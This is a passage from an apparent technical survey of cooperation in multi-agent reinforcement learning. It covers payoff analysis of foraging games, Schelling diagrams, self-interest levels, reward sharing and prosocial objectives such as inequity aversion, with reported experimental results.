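| What the others eat | Return from eating red | Return from eating green | Return from eating blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Blue | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

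If all five agents eat red, each gets 1 point. If all eat green (sharing), each gets 2, and if all eat blue (altruism), each gets 3. For a single agent the order is reversed, since red is always best for the eater and blue always worst. Sharing therefore comes second both for the group and for the individual.

This result depends on the rewards and the group size. With five agents, sharing is the best choice for both the agent and the group only if a green mushroom is worth more than 5 points in total. At 6 points, for example, its eater would get 1.2, more than the 1 point from a red mushroom. With two agents and the original rewards, the eater gets 1 point from either kind, so it loses nothing by sharing. Each further agent increases what the eater gives up by sharing, just as each further harvester does in Commons Harvest.

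#### Eating times and regrowth

Counting points per mushroom leaves out the time it takes to eat them. An agent eats a red mushroom instantly but stands still for 5 steps after a green one and for 10 steps after a blue one. If it takes $w$ steps to walk to the next mushroom, the group gains per step of that agent's time

$$\frac{1}{w}\ \text{(red)}, \qquad \frac{2}{w+5}\ \text{(green)}, \qquad \frac{3}{w+10}\ \text{(blue)}.$$

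At $w = 5$, red, green and blue all yield 0.2 points per step. When mushrooms are closer together than that, red is best for the group as well as for the eater. At $w = 2$, for instance, red yields 0.5 points per step and blue 0.25. When mushrooms are further apart, blue is best. Green is never better than both of the others.

Eating blue mushrooms causes the most regrowth. When an agent eats a blue mushroom, a red one regrows with probability 0.25, a green one with probability 0.4 and a blue one with probability 0.6. Eating a green mushroom can bring back only red and green ones, and eating a red one can bring back only red. If each meal brings back at most one mushroom of each colour, eating a red mushroom produces 0.25 new ones on average, a green one 0.65 and a blue one 1.25. A group that eats only red soon has to walk further for each mushroom and loses its advantage in eating time.

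Regrowth can make eating a blue mushroom worthwhile even for a selfish agent. On the same assumption, and if the other four agents eat all the blue and green mushrooms that follow, the eater gets back 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.61 points from the first new mushrooms. Counting all later mushrooms too and ignoring delay, it gets back about 1.8 points, compared with 1 point for eating a red mushroom. This holds only if nobody else would have eaten that blue mushroom. If another agent would have eaten it, the selfish agent does better to leave it, since it then gets 0.75 points at once and the same regrowth later.

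So with these settings, a group does best in the long run by eating blue mushrooms, but while mushrooms are very close together it does best by eating red ones. An experimenter who measures cooperation by counting green mushrooms would miss both strategies.

### When the resource changes the payoffs

In Commons Harvest the temptation to take an apple depends on how many are left, and what agents take changes how many are left. Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, study this feedback in a simpler setting with no map. Members of a large population meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs shift between an abundant and a scarce version. The level of the resource, $n$, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

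$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \varepsilon\,n(1-n)\big[(1+\theta)x - 1\big],$$

where $x$ is the fraction of cooperators, $\varepsilon$ is the speed of the environment and $\theta$ is how fast cooperators restore the resource relative to how fast defectors deplete it. The resource recovers whenever $x$ is above $1/(1+\theta)$. Strategies that earn more become more common.

Without intervention, everyone eventually defects and the resource runs out. Cao and colleagues add a fine for defectors, imposed either when the resource is abundant or when it is scarce. Suppose that in the abundant state a defector earns 2 points more than a cooperator would against a cooperating partner, and 1 point more against a defecting partner. Suppose also that $\theta = 3$, so the resource recovers if more than a quarter of the population cooperates.

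- A fine above 2 points in times of abundance makes full cooperation stable, because defecting no longer pays even against a cooperator.
- A fine of 1.5 leads to a stable mixture. When half the population cooperates, a defector's average gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which the fine cancels exactly, and the resource stays full.
- Below 1.25, which is the average gain when a quarter cooperate, the fine cannot keep the resource full.

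Even a large fine doesn't guarantee cooperation. A fine that applies only when the resource is abundant has no effect if the resource has already collapsed, so universal defection also remains stable and the outcome depends on the starting point. Fining only in times of scarcity works worse. The fine disappears once the resource has recovered, defectors again do better than cooperators, and full cooperation cannot last. Cao and colleagues find that fining only in scarcity can produce cycles between cooperation and defection. They conclude that penalties should come early, while the resource is still in good condition, but they take the fine as given and don't model who would pay to enforce it.

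Perolat and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether early penalties deter anyone, even though the harvest recovered as agents extended their tagging from times of scarcity to times of abundance. The agents tagged rivals to get more apples for themselves, and the stock benefited because fewer agents were harvesting.

Payoffs also depend on the rule for dividing what a common pool produces. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulate individuals on a network, each with a pool shared with its neighbours. A cooperator contributes at least 1 unit to its own pool and to each neighbour's. The pools grow up to a limit, and a rule divides the contents among the members. Individuals adopt strategies according to the payoffs they bring.

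If everyone has four neighbours and a pool is below its limit, an equal split gives a contributor only a fifth of what its unit has grown to. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the pool grows fivefold in a round. Under equal splitting, cooperation and resources fell almost to zero. Splitting in proportion to contributions returns the full grown unit to the contributor, which removes this incentive to withhold, yet cooperation stayed at about 50% and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. Wealthy individuals can contribute more and so receive more, while those with too few units to contribute the minimum cannot cooperate at all. Oin and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Exhaustion has the same effect in Mazzolini and Celani's game, where a player that has eaten too little brings nothing home for anyone.

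The limit on growth makes the loss of contributors worse, because the limit is proportional to the number of cooperators in a pool multiplied by the fraction of members who cooperate. A pool of five with three cooperators can therefore hold only 36% as much as one in which all five cooperate.

Oin and colleagues then trained a planner by reinforcement learning to choose the split for each pool in every round. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% after 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. They also reduced its behaviour to a simpler rule that worked almost as well. The rule protects individuals with few connections from the poverty trap, rewards contributions by those with a moderate number, and redistributes resources that would otherwise pile up at the hubs. The best split depended on who was at risk of dropping out, and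 was neither equal nor fully proportional. But the planner isn't a player and owns none of the food, so its success doesn't show that any individual would choose to divide its own food this way.

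## Measuring how strongly an environment rewards cooperation

A designer can calculate by hand the incentive to overharvest a patch of five apples. A full map with seven learning agents is too complex for that, so researchers run the environment and measure the incentive. They mainly use Schelling diagrams, which show what an agent gains or loses by defecting, and the self-interest level, a single number that measures how far selfish agents are from cooperating.

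### Schelling diagrams

A Schelling diagram has one line for what an additional agent earns if it cooperates and another for what it earns if it defects, both plotted against $l$, the number of *other* agents that cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines these lines as $R_c(l+1)$ and $R_d(l)$, where $R_c(m)$ and $R_d(m)$ are the average returns of cooperators and defectors in a group with $m$ cooperators. The first line uses $l+1$ because it counts the additional agent as a cooperator.

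*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives an example from a version of the Stag Hunt in which six players each either paddle or flail. When three of the other five paddle, a player earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

The incentive to defect depends on which line is higher, and it reverses where they cross.

| Higher line | Type of game | What selfish agents do |
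|---|---|---|
| Defection throughout | Prisoner's Dilemma | All defect |
| Defection on the left, cooperation on the right | Stag Hunt | Cooperate only if enough others do |
| Cooperation on the left, defection on the right | Chicken | Settle near the crossing, some cooperating and some not |
| Cooperation throughout | No dilemma | All cooperate |

In a Stag Hunt, the crossing is a tipping point. To its left, each cooperator gains by defecting, so cooperation breaks down, and to its right, each defector gains by cooperating. A parameter change that moves the crossing to the left therefore lets sharing spread from a smaller initial group.

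The diagram also shows the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each earn more than they would if everyone defected. Such a coalition can exist even if the payoff curves never cross. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in Clean Up and a version of Commons Harvest, even exploited cooperators earned more than agents do when all defect, although an individual was still better off defecting.

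To draw the lines, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues forced these behaviors by changing the environment. They stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest, which made them cooperators, and removed some agents' ability to clean in Clean Up, which made them defectors. Willis and colleagues instead trained cooperating and defecting policies separately and ran 225 episodes with every possible mixture. Their defectors in Clean Up still cleaned the river, but typically waited until it was dirtier.

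A diagram therefore compares two particular policies, and a third might beat both. For example, a diagram of keepers and sharers would need a third line to show whether giving everything away does better than either.

A diagram also applies to only one set of parameters. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generates versions of Commons Harvest from about 60 million possible rule sets, which vary how much apples are worth and how fast they regrow at each stage of ripeness, so its definition of a social dilemma applies to each configuration separately.

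### The self-interest level

A diagram shows whether an agent gets more reward by defecting, but it measures reward in the game's own points, which makes games hard to compare. The self-interest level $s^*$ is a proportion, so it can be compared across games. It is the largest share $s$ of its own reward that each agent can keep under reward sharing such that cooperating is still its best choice whatever the others do.

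Suppose two agents can help each other, and helping costs the helper $c$ and gives its partner $b$. The helper feels a fraction $s$ of its own loss and receives a fraction $1-s$ of its partner's gain, so it should help if

$$(1-s)\,b > s\,c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s^* = \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, $s^*$ is 3/4. If an agent keeps three quarters of its reward, defecting earns it 1 extra point, of which it keeps 0.75. Its partner earns 3 points less, so the agent's quarter share of its partner's reward falls by 0.75.

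If the $n-1$ other agents split the same benefit equally, each agent has a smaller stake in any one of the others, and $s^*$ falls to $b/(b+(n-1)c)$. With the same values of $b$ and $c$ as before, this gives 0.6 for three agents and 0.33 for seven.

In a public goods game, a multiplier $k$ applies to every contribution, and all $n$ agents, including the contributor, split the result equally. Contributing one unit costs the contributor $1 - k/n$ and gives each of the others $k/n$. With reward sharing, the contributor's return changes by

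$$s\left(\frac{k}{n}-1\right) + (1-s)\,\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k}{n} - s,$$

so $s^* = k/n$. With five agents and a multiplier of 2, each agent can keep at most 40% of its own reward.

The lowest possible value is $1/n$, at which agents maximise the collective return. The highest is 1, at which a selfish agent cooperates whatever the others do and no reward sharing is needed, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. The value is 1 in the public goods game when $k$ equals $n$, because the contributor then gets back everything it puts in.

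In the two-player game, $s^*$ reaches 1 if enough of the benefit comes back to the helper. If a fraction $f$ comes back, the helper loses a net $c - fb$ and the partner gains $(1-f)b$. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, $s^*$ rises from 0.75 when nothing comes back to 0.86 when a fifth does, and to 1 when a third does. Reward sharing can therefore encourage helping by making agents care about each other, even where helping lowers the helper's own reward. Changing the parameters can encourage it by making helping benefit agents that care only about themselves.

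For $s^*$ to be 1, a game must be free of fear as well as greed. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, but Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who introduced the measure for matrix games, calculate an $s^*$ of 2/3. Fear remains because an agent that faces a defector gains 1 by defecting too, while its partner loses 2. The same calculation gives 0.95 for Mazzolini and Celani's game in the worked case where a selfish gatherer keeps 75% of the food. If the gatherer can keep less than 72.5%, $s^*$ rises to 1 and the dilemma disappears.

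### Unequal players

Giving everyone the same stake in everyone else is wasteful when agents affect only some of the others. For such cases, Willis and colleagues define a general self-interest level, $g^*$. Each agent can promise a different share of its reward to each other agent, and some agent will keep the smallest share of its own reward. The general self-interest level is the highest value this smallest share can take while cooperation remains everyone's best choice.

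Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each can give up 1 point so that the next agent gains 3. If each agent must share equally with the other two, it can keep at most 60% of its rewards if helping is to be worthwhile for everyone. If each shares only with the agent that can help it, the limit rises to 75% and stays there as the ring grows. When each agent's help benefits everyone equally, choosing whom to share with doesn't raise the limit, which approaches zero in very large groups.

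One central agent can also limit how much reward every agent can keep. In the game Tycoon, one agent interacts with all the others, who interact only with it. The tycoon has to give each of them a reason to cooperate, so with seven agents it can keep only a third of its reward. The others have reward left over, but keeping it would bring back the temptation to defect.

These transfers need not be fair. Willis and colleagues also triple one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation earns it 9 and its partner 3. The arrangement that lets both keep the most leaves them with 6 each. The richer player still gets more than the 3 it would earn from mutual defection, but it could reasonably ask for a larger share.

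A linear program computes $g^*$ by checking every combination of choices. Its running time roughly triples with each added player and reaches 86 seconds for 17 players on a laptop. The method needs a complete payoff table, which a foraging map doesn't have. Extending $g^*$ to such environments remains future work.

### Estimates for three foraging worlds

Willis and colleagues measured the ordinary self-interest level by training agents instead of using a payoff table. Their 2025 experiments used seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, and five in Externality Mushrooms.

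They added agents one at a time, so that agents learned how the environment worked before facing a full group. They then introduced reward sharing and lowered $s$ in stages. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The test is demanding because agents start with selfish policies. If agents abandon those policies at some value of $s$, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value.

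In Commons Harvest, groups of five to seven agents had exhausted the apples before reward sharing began. The table shows the collective return (mean and standard deviation) after training at values of $s$ near the threshold. The second column gives the weight of an agent's own reward relative to that of any one other agent's reward.

| $s$ | Own weight : other's weight | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
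|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 : 1 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 4 : 3 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

To choose the threshold, they took the $s$ with the highest mean and used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to find which other values did worse. The largest $s$ that was not significantly worse became the estimate. This put $s^*$ between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up.

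The difference between the two games depends on the p-value cutoff. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and in Clean Up the p-value at $s = 0.29$ was 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

An agent that weighs its own reward 2.5 times as much as another's will refrain from overharvesting only if the others lose more than 2.5 apples in total for each apple it gains. If the estimate for Commons Harvest is right, that loss is between 2.5 and 3 apples where the temptation to overharvest is greatest.

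The collective return doesn't show how cooperation affects individuals. After training with reward sharing in Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full time and ate no apples. This helped the group, but it wasn't strategic sharing, because the cleaner earned none of the game's own points and would have earned more by eating.

### When agents fail to learn

In Externality Mushrooms, reward sharing slightly lowered the collective return. This could mean either that selfish agents already had good reason to cooperate or that agents couldn't learn to cooperate even when they had a reason.

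Willis and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram using cooperators from the training that added agents gradually and defectors that had trained in a full group from the start. Agents were generally better off as cooperators even without reward sharing, because they later gained when others ate the green mushrooms that had regrown. The collective return was highest with one defector, so the game did not meet the condition that each additional cooperator raises that return.

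Yet the agents that trained in a full group ate almost only red mushrooms, although each would have gained by switching. The reward for eating a green mushroom comes many steps later, through what other agents eat, and the learning algorithm didn't link that reward to the earlier choice. Gradual training helped because the eater gets a larger share of a green mushroom's reward in a small group. Someone who looked only at the full-group training would have wrongly concluded that the environment rewards selfishness.

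Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) include a Mushrooms environment in *SocialJax* and conclude from Schelling diagrams that their environments do capture social dilemmas. The two results are compatible because SocialJax uses different maps and takes its definition of a social dilemma from Hughes and colleagues, who allow the group's best outcome to include some defectors.

Poor learning can also hide a real dilemma. Willis and colleagues treat the return of agents trained at $s = 1/n$ as that of full cooperation, but in Commons Harvest those seven agents together collected less than one agent alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in a corner and shared the seventh's reward. If these agents had done as badly as selfish ones, the measured return would not have dropped as $s$ rose, and the estimate would have been 1.

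Estimates also depend on the agents' starting point. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had trained alone, groups also learned to cooperate at a value of $s$ slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The estimate therefore measures how much reward sharing it takes to get a group to cooperate after it has learned to be selfish, and a group that hasn't learned to be selfish may need less.

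### Separating payoffs from rewards

Pant and Yu's Coopetition-Gym (2026) makes some of these checks routine. Its environments have no maps. At each step an agent chooses how much of an endowment to put into cooperation, and formulas determine the payoffs. Researchers can keep these payoffs fixed while they train agents on any of three rewards:

- *private*, the agent's own payoff
- *integrated*, its own payoff plus a weighted share of each partner's
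- *cooperative*, the average payoff of all agents

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under both private and integrated rewards. The best-performing type of algorithm differed between the two in 11 of the 20 environments. In one modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner did 8.1% better than the best method with centralised training when rewards were private, but 1.7% worse when they were integrated. Testing a single algorithm therefore isn't enough to determine how a reward scheme affects behaviour.

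Pant and Yu also calculate the share of each algorithm's return that comes from the partner terms. The median is 60% in collective-action environments and 24% in trust environments. This share doesn't measure how much behaviour changed, because the integrated reward adds partners' payoffs to the agent's own, whereas reward sharing keeps the total constant. For two agents with equal payoffs and a weight of 0.5 on the partner, a third of the integrated reward comes from the partner even if both act as before.

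Changing the reward can also break training. In an environment modelled on the Apache software project, three related algorithms produced undefined values in all 78 runs with integrated or cooperative rewards, but in only 4 of 39 runs with private rewards. Shorter runs with different settings failed under all three reward schemes, so the scheme wasn't the only cause. These failures aren't evidence that agents lacked a reason to cooperate.

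Pant and Yu's audit is a more direct test that involves no learning. It fixes every agent's contribution at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, then halves one agent's contribution and checks whether that agent gains while the others lose. The result depends only on the environment, but the audit can't detect the benefits of policies that respond to what other agents do.

A further experiment, by Pant and Yu, shows why such a test is useful. Two agents chose how much of the joint gains to appropriate, while the researchers varied how much an appropriator captured and how much appropriation damaged the common pool. With 30 seeds at each of 25 settings, one algorithm appropriated more when it could capture more and generally less when the damage was greater. The other stopped appropriating altogether at most settings, and at one of these it still stopped when the researchers made it explore up to 20 times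 as strongly. Anyone using only the second algorithm would have concluded that agents had no temptation to appropriate at most of these settings.

### A procedure for sweeping parameters

These results suggest a sequence for finding the parameters at which sharing beats both keeping everything and giving everything away.

1. *Predict the threshold.* Estimate what a gift costs, what the receiver gains and how much comes back, and choose values on both sides of the point where giving should start to pay. Keep other conditions comparable, as Willis and colleagues did when they adapted Clean Up to smaller groups.
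2. *Script the baselines.* Write one policy that keeps everything, one that gives everything away, and several that give intermediate amounts. Scripts don't depend on whether an algorithm can learn them.
3. *Change one agent at a time.* Put each policy into a group of sharers, then into a group of keepers, and record the agent's own return and the collective return in the game's own points. The group of sharers tests for greed and the group of keepers for fear.
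4. *Look for a better reply.* Train a single agent against fixed sharers. If it earns more than the scripted sharer, sharing isn't stable, whatever the scripts suggested.
5. *Train the whole group.* Use at least two algorithms, and start some runs from selfish policies and others from sharing ones. If the scripts show that sharing pays but no group learns it, the problem is learning rather than incentives.
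6. *Measure the remaining gap.* Where selfishness still pays, lower $s$ until the group cooperates.

A variant of a public goods game from Willis and colleagues shows what the scripted part of such a sweep can be used to find. Five agents have 1 unit each. The first 0.4 units an agent contributes are multiplied by $k_1$, and anything beyond that by 0.5. A sharer contributes 0.4 units, and one agent plays with four sharers.

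| $k_1$ | Own return: keep / share / give all | Collective return: keep / share / give all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.26 / 0.92 / 0.38 | 4.68 / 4.60 / 4.30 |
| 3 | 1.96 / 1.80 / 1.26 | 8.20 / 9.00 / 8.70 |
| 6 | 2.92 / 3.00 / 2.46 | 13.00 / 15.00 / 14.70 |

When $k_1$ is below 1, keeping everything is best for both the agent and the group. Between 1 and 5 there is a dilemma, with $s^* = k_1/5$, because sharing is best for the group but keeping everything is best for the agent. Above 5, sharing is best for both. Giving everything away is never best here, because contributions beyond 0.4 units lose half their value. If the second multiplier were 2 instead of 0.5, the group would do best when everyone gave everything, and a sweep without the fully altruistic baseline would not show this.

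Each setting also needs several seeds, and the designer should look at each seed's result individually. At $s = 0.46$ in Commons Harvest, the standard deviation was larger than the mean of 208, which suggests that some groups preserved the apples while others destroyed them. The mean may therefore not be close to the result of any group.

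## Agents that put a fixed weight on others' outcomes

Reward sharing, which Willis and colleagues use to measure a dilemma, can also resolve one. If agents have no selfish reason to cooperate, a designer can add other agents' outcomes to what each agent tries to maximise. Researchers have tried several formulas for this, all with parameters that stay the same regardless of who the partner is or how it has behaved.

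### Formulas for caring about others

*Benevolence* is the simplest. The agent adds the average return of the others, $\bar G_{-i}$, to its own with a weight $w$:

$$U_i = G_i + w\,\bar G_{-i}$$

For two agents, this is equivalent to reward sharing with $w = (1-s)/s$. A gift that reduces the giver's reward by $c$ and raises the partner's by $b$ is worth making if $w > c/b$.

*Social value orientation*, a concept from psychology, expresses the same balance as an angle $\phi$:

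$$U_i = \cos\phi\; G_i + \sin\phi\; \bar G_{-i}$$

This amounts to $w = \tan\phi$, so $w$ is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45°. McKee and colleagues use the angle differently, as a target $\theta^*$ for how rewards should be distributed:

$$U_i = r_i - k\,\left|\theta^* - \theta_i\right|, \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}$$

Here $k$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. If an agent has recently earned 2 and the others 1 on average, $\theta_i$ is about 27°. If the agent's target is 45°, its penalty would shrink if the others earned more or it earned less.

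*Inequity aversion* comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Hughes and colleagues adapted to Markov games. An agent loses utility both when it is behind and when it is ahead:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The $\alpha$ term is a simple model of envy, and the $\beta$ term is a simple model of guilt. With two inequity-averse agents, the one that is ahead is generous. It maximises $(1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j$, which is reward sharing with $s = 1-\beta$. The one that is behind maximises $(1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j$, so it gains when its partner's reward falls.

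Agents on a map rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compare running sums of recent rewards. An apple stays in the sum for many steps, and an agent that is ahead is penalized at each step, so a small $\beta$ can have a large effect. If the sum decays by 5% per step, the total penalty for getting one apple ahead is $20\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, which gave their strongest results (along with $\alpha = 5$), this penalty equals the reward for the apple.

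Two newer formulas combine a concern for the total with a concern for equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use

$$U_i = \left(a\,G_i^{\rho} + (1-a)\,G_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The selfishness coefficient $a$ runs from 0 (only the partner counts) to 1 (only the agent itself counts). At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a plain weighted average, and the lower $\rho$ is, the more the agent dislikes unequal returns. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, take logarithms, following an idea from telecommunications called *proportional fairness*:

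$$U_i = \log G_i + w\sum_{j\neq i}\log G_j$$

Raising a poor agent's harvest from 2 apples to 4 then counts as much as raising a rich agent's from 20 to 40.

The formulas differ even in the simplest case. Suppose an agent holds 8 units of food, each unit is worth the same to it and to its partner, and giving food away has no later effects.

| Objective | Units given away |
|---|---|
| Benevolence with $w$ below 1, or an angle below 45° | 0 |
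| Benevolence with $w$ above 1, or an angle above 45° | 8 |
| Inequity aversion with $\beta$ below 1/2 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with $\beta$ above 1/2 | 4 |
| Altruism and fairness with $a = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.2$ | 5.9 |
| Proportional fairness with $w = 0.7$ | 3.3 |
| Proportional fairness with $w = 1$ | 4 |

A benevolent agent gives everything or nothing unless the benefit of giving levels off. The other formulas build this levelling-off into the agent's preferences, so the agent gives away part of its food even when sharing creates no value. This sharing isn't strategic, because the agent ends up with less food.

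Hughes and colleagues saw agents share in a game called Dictate apples. Two players are in separate rooms, and all the apples start in the left one. The left player can press a button that sends all uneaten apples to the right room. Selfish agents never pressed it, while agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often, even though this could only reduce their own harvest.

### Raising the weight

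McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Clean Up and a version of Commons Harvest, with five agents playing in each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target angle, while in others the angles varied around a mean. The table gives average collective returns, with equality in brackets. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal rewards.

| Target angle | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
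|---|---|---|
| 0° for all | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| 45° for all | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| 90° for all | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Clean Up, where they can come close to meeting the target when they all earn nothing. Agents with a 90° target earned much more in total, but a few of them got most of the reward. McKee and colleagues explain that even when every agent wants the others to have the reward, someone has to eat the apples, so most agents support the group and a minority specialise in eating. In Clean Up, mixed populations avoided this and did best on both total reward and equality. The comparison somewhat favours agents with a 90° target, because the researchers chose the penalty size $k$ by testing populations of those agents and then used it for all the others.

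Wei and colleagues varied the weight more systematically, with two agents. In their main Clean Up experiment, each cleaning attempt failed half the time, which made cleaning harder than usual. They chose $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ after a preliminary search and trained ten pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes.

| What each agent maximises | Reward per step (pair) | Equality of reward | Cleaning per step (pair) | Equality of cleaning |
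|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Average reward of both | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Pairs that maximised their average reward cleaned nearly as much as the altruism-and-fairness pairs, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. With the new altruism-and-fairness objective, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs. When cleaning always worked, this fell to six of ten, still more than with any other method.

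Wei and colleagues then held $\rho$ at 0.6 and lowered the selfishness parameter $a$ to see what each parameter does. With each reduction from 0.9 to 0.1, the agents cleaned more and divided the cleaning more evenly. When $a$ became extremely small, both rewards and work became much less equal.

The formula may explain the fall. At $a = 0$ it reduces to the partner's return whatever $\rho$ is, so it no longer rewards equality or the agent's own eating. Each agent is then rewarded only when the other eats, which is the same problem McKee and colleagues' altruists had. In these experiments, altruism led the pair to clean the river, while lowering $\rho$ at a fixed $a$ of 0.3 made rewards and work more equal but hardly changed how much the pair cleaned.

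Fairness helped less in Commons Harvest, because agents can overharvest equally. Selfish pairs used up the apples and still had an equality of 0.99. Pairs with $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.6$ earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs, and their apples lasted to the end of the episode. This comparison used one random seed per method, so it is weaker evidence than the Clean Up results. With five agents, even a very strong preference for equality ($\rho = -10$) only partly prevented the decline.

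Xu and colleagues tested proportional fairness, a logarithmic objective, with seven agents in Clean Up, using short episodes of 100 steps. When all agents gave everyone equal weight ($w = 1$), those with the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, while those that maximised the plain sum of rewards collected about 40. In the plain-sum group, two agents ate and the other five cleaned or did nothing, giving a Gini coefficient near 0.8.

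Under the logarithmic objective, agents trained with the more stable of Xu and colleagues' two algorithms collected the most apples at $w = 0.7$, fewer at $w = 0.2$, and the fewest at $w = 1$, where equality was also lowest. Agents trained with the other algorithm did best at $w = 0.5$, but training was so erratic that Xu and colleagues call these results difficult to interpret. They also note that apples grew too fast for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply, so the best weight might be different where food is scarce.

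### Guilt, envy and who does the work

Guilt and envy solve different problems. In Clean Up, groups of five agents with guilt settled into having two members who consistently cleaned a lot. An agent that has eaten more than its share can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this grows apples for the others. Envy didn't help in Clean Up because, although an envious agent can fine those who eat more, the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

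In Commons Harvest, by contrast, even one envious agent among five could sustain the harvest by fining agents that took too much. The group ate more apples but lost a great deal of reward to fines. Guilt brought only a small improvement. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up or the envy signal in Commons Harvest. Inequity aversion therefore works partly by giving agents an immediate reason to avoid actions whose harm comes much later.

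All these agents need access to the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what reward it would have received in that agent's place. This estimate replaces the other agent's actual reward in a standard formula for benevolence, social value orientation or inequity aversion. During training, the agents still have access to one another's observations and actions, but not to one another's rewards.

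The researchers used the estimates in two methods. The first adds the social term to the agent's reward. The second leaves the reward unchanged but adjusts how strongly training reinforces each action, giving an action more credit if other agents then did better than expected. They tuned each method on a few random seeds and then trained it on eight new ones.

The simplest of their three games is Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever and lose 1 point each so that the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 each, for a maximum total of 17. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever, because pulling it only benefits others. Agents using self-referenced benevolence or inequity aversion reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same individuals pulled the lever in every episode. When the researchers added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes,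 the agents shared the lever-pulling, but their total fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

In Clean Up with five agents, the most productive group consisted of benevolent agents that saw the true rewards. It collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member earned nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Inequity-averse agents with self-referenced estimates collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

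Those agents also collected more in total than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, and their poorest member received more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues think accurate rewards can mislead an agent with a guilt penalty. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong guilt penalty and true rewards, agents stopped eating altogether. The self-referenced agents avoided this mistake because their comparison also included a prediction of future rewards from each agent's current position.

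That prediction became misleading when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, and inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. The type of benevolent agent that changes how training reinforces actions kept up its harvest in Clean Up.

Commons Harvest was harder for the self-referenced agents. Benevolent ones collected about twice as many apples as selfish agents, but benevolent agents with true rewards collected even more. Nearly all of that extra harvest went to a single agent. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended with a collective return of −1,935 because they either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at each other.

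Self-reference assumes that agents value the same things. Even when two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, which the others couldn't know, self-reference divided returns more evenly than true rewards did. No method led agents to leave more apples for those that valued them more.

### Agents that regulate their own energy

Another group of experiments replaces points with bodily needs. A *homeostatic* agent tries to keep an internal variable such as energy close to a desired level, as an animal does. Its reward at each step is the reduction in its *drive*, $D$, which measures how far it is from that level:

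$$r_{t+1} = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

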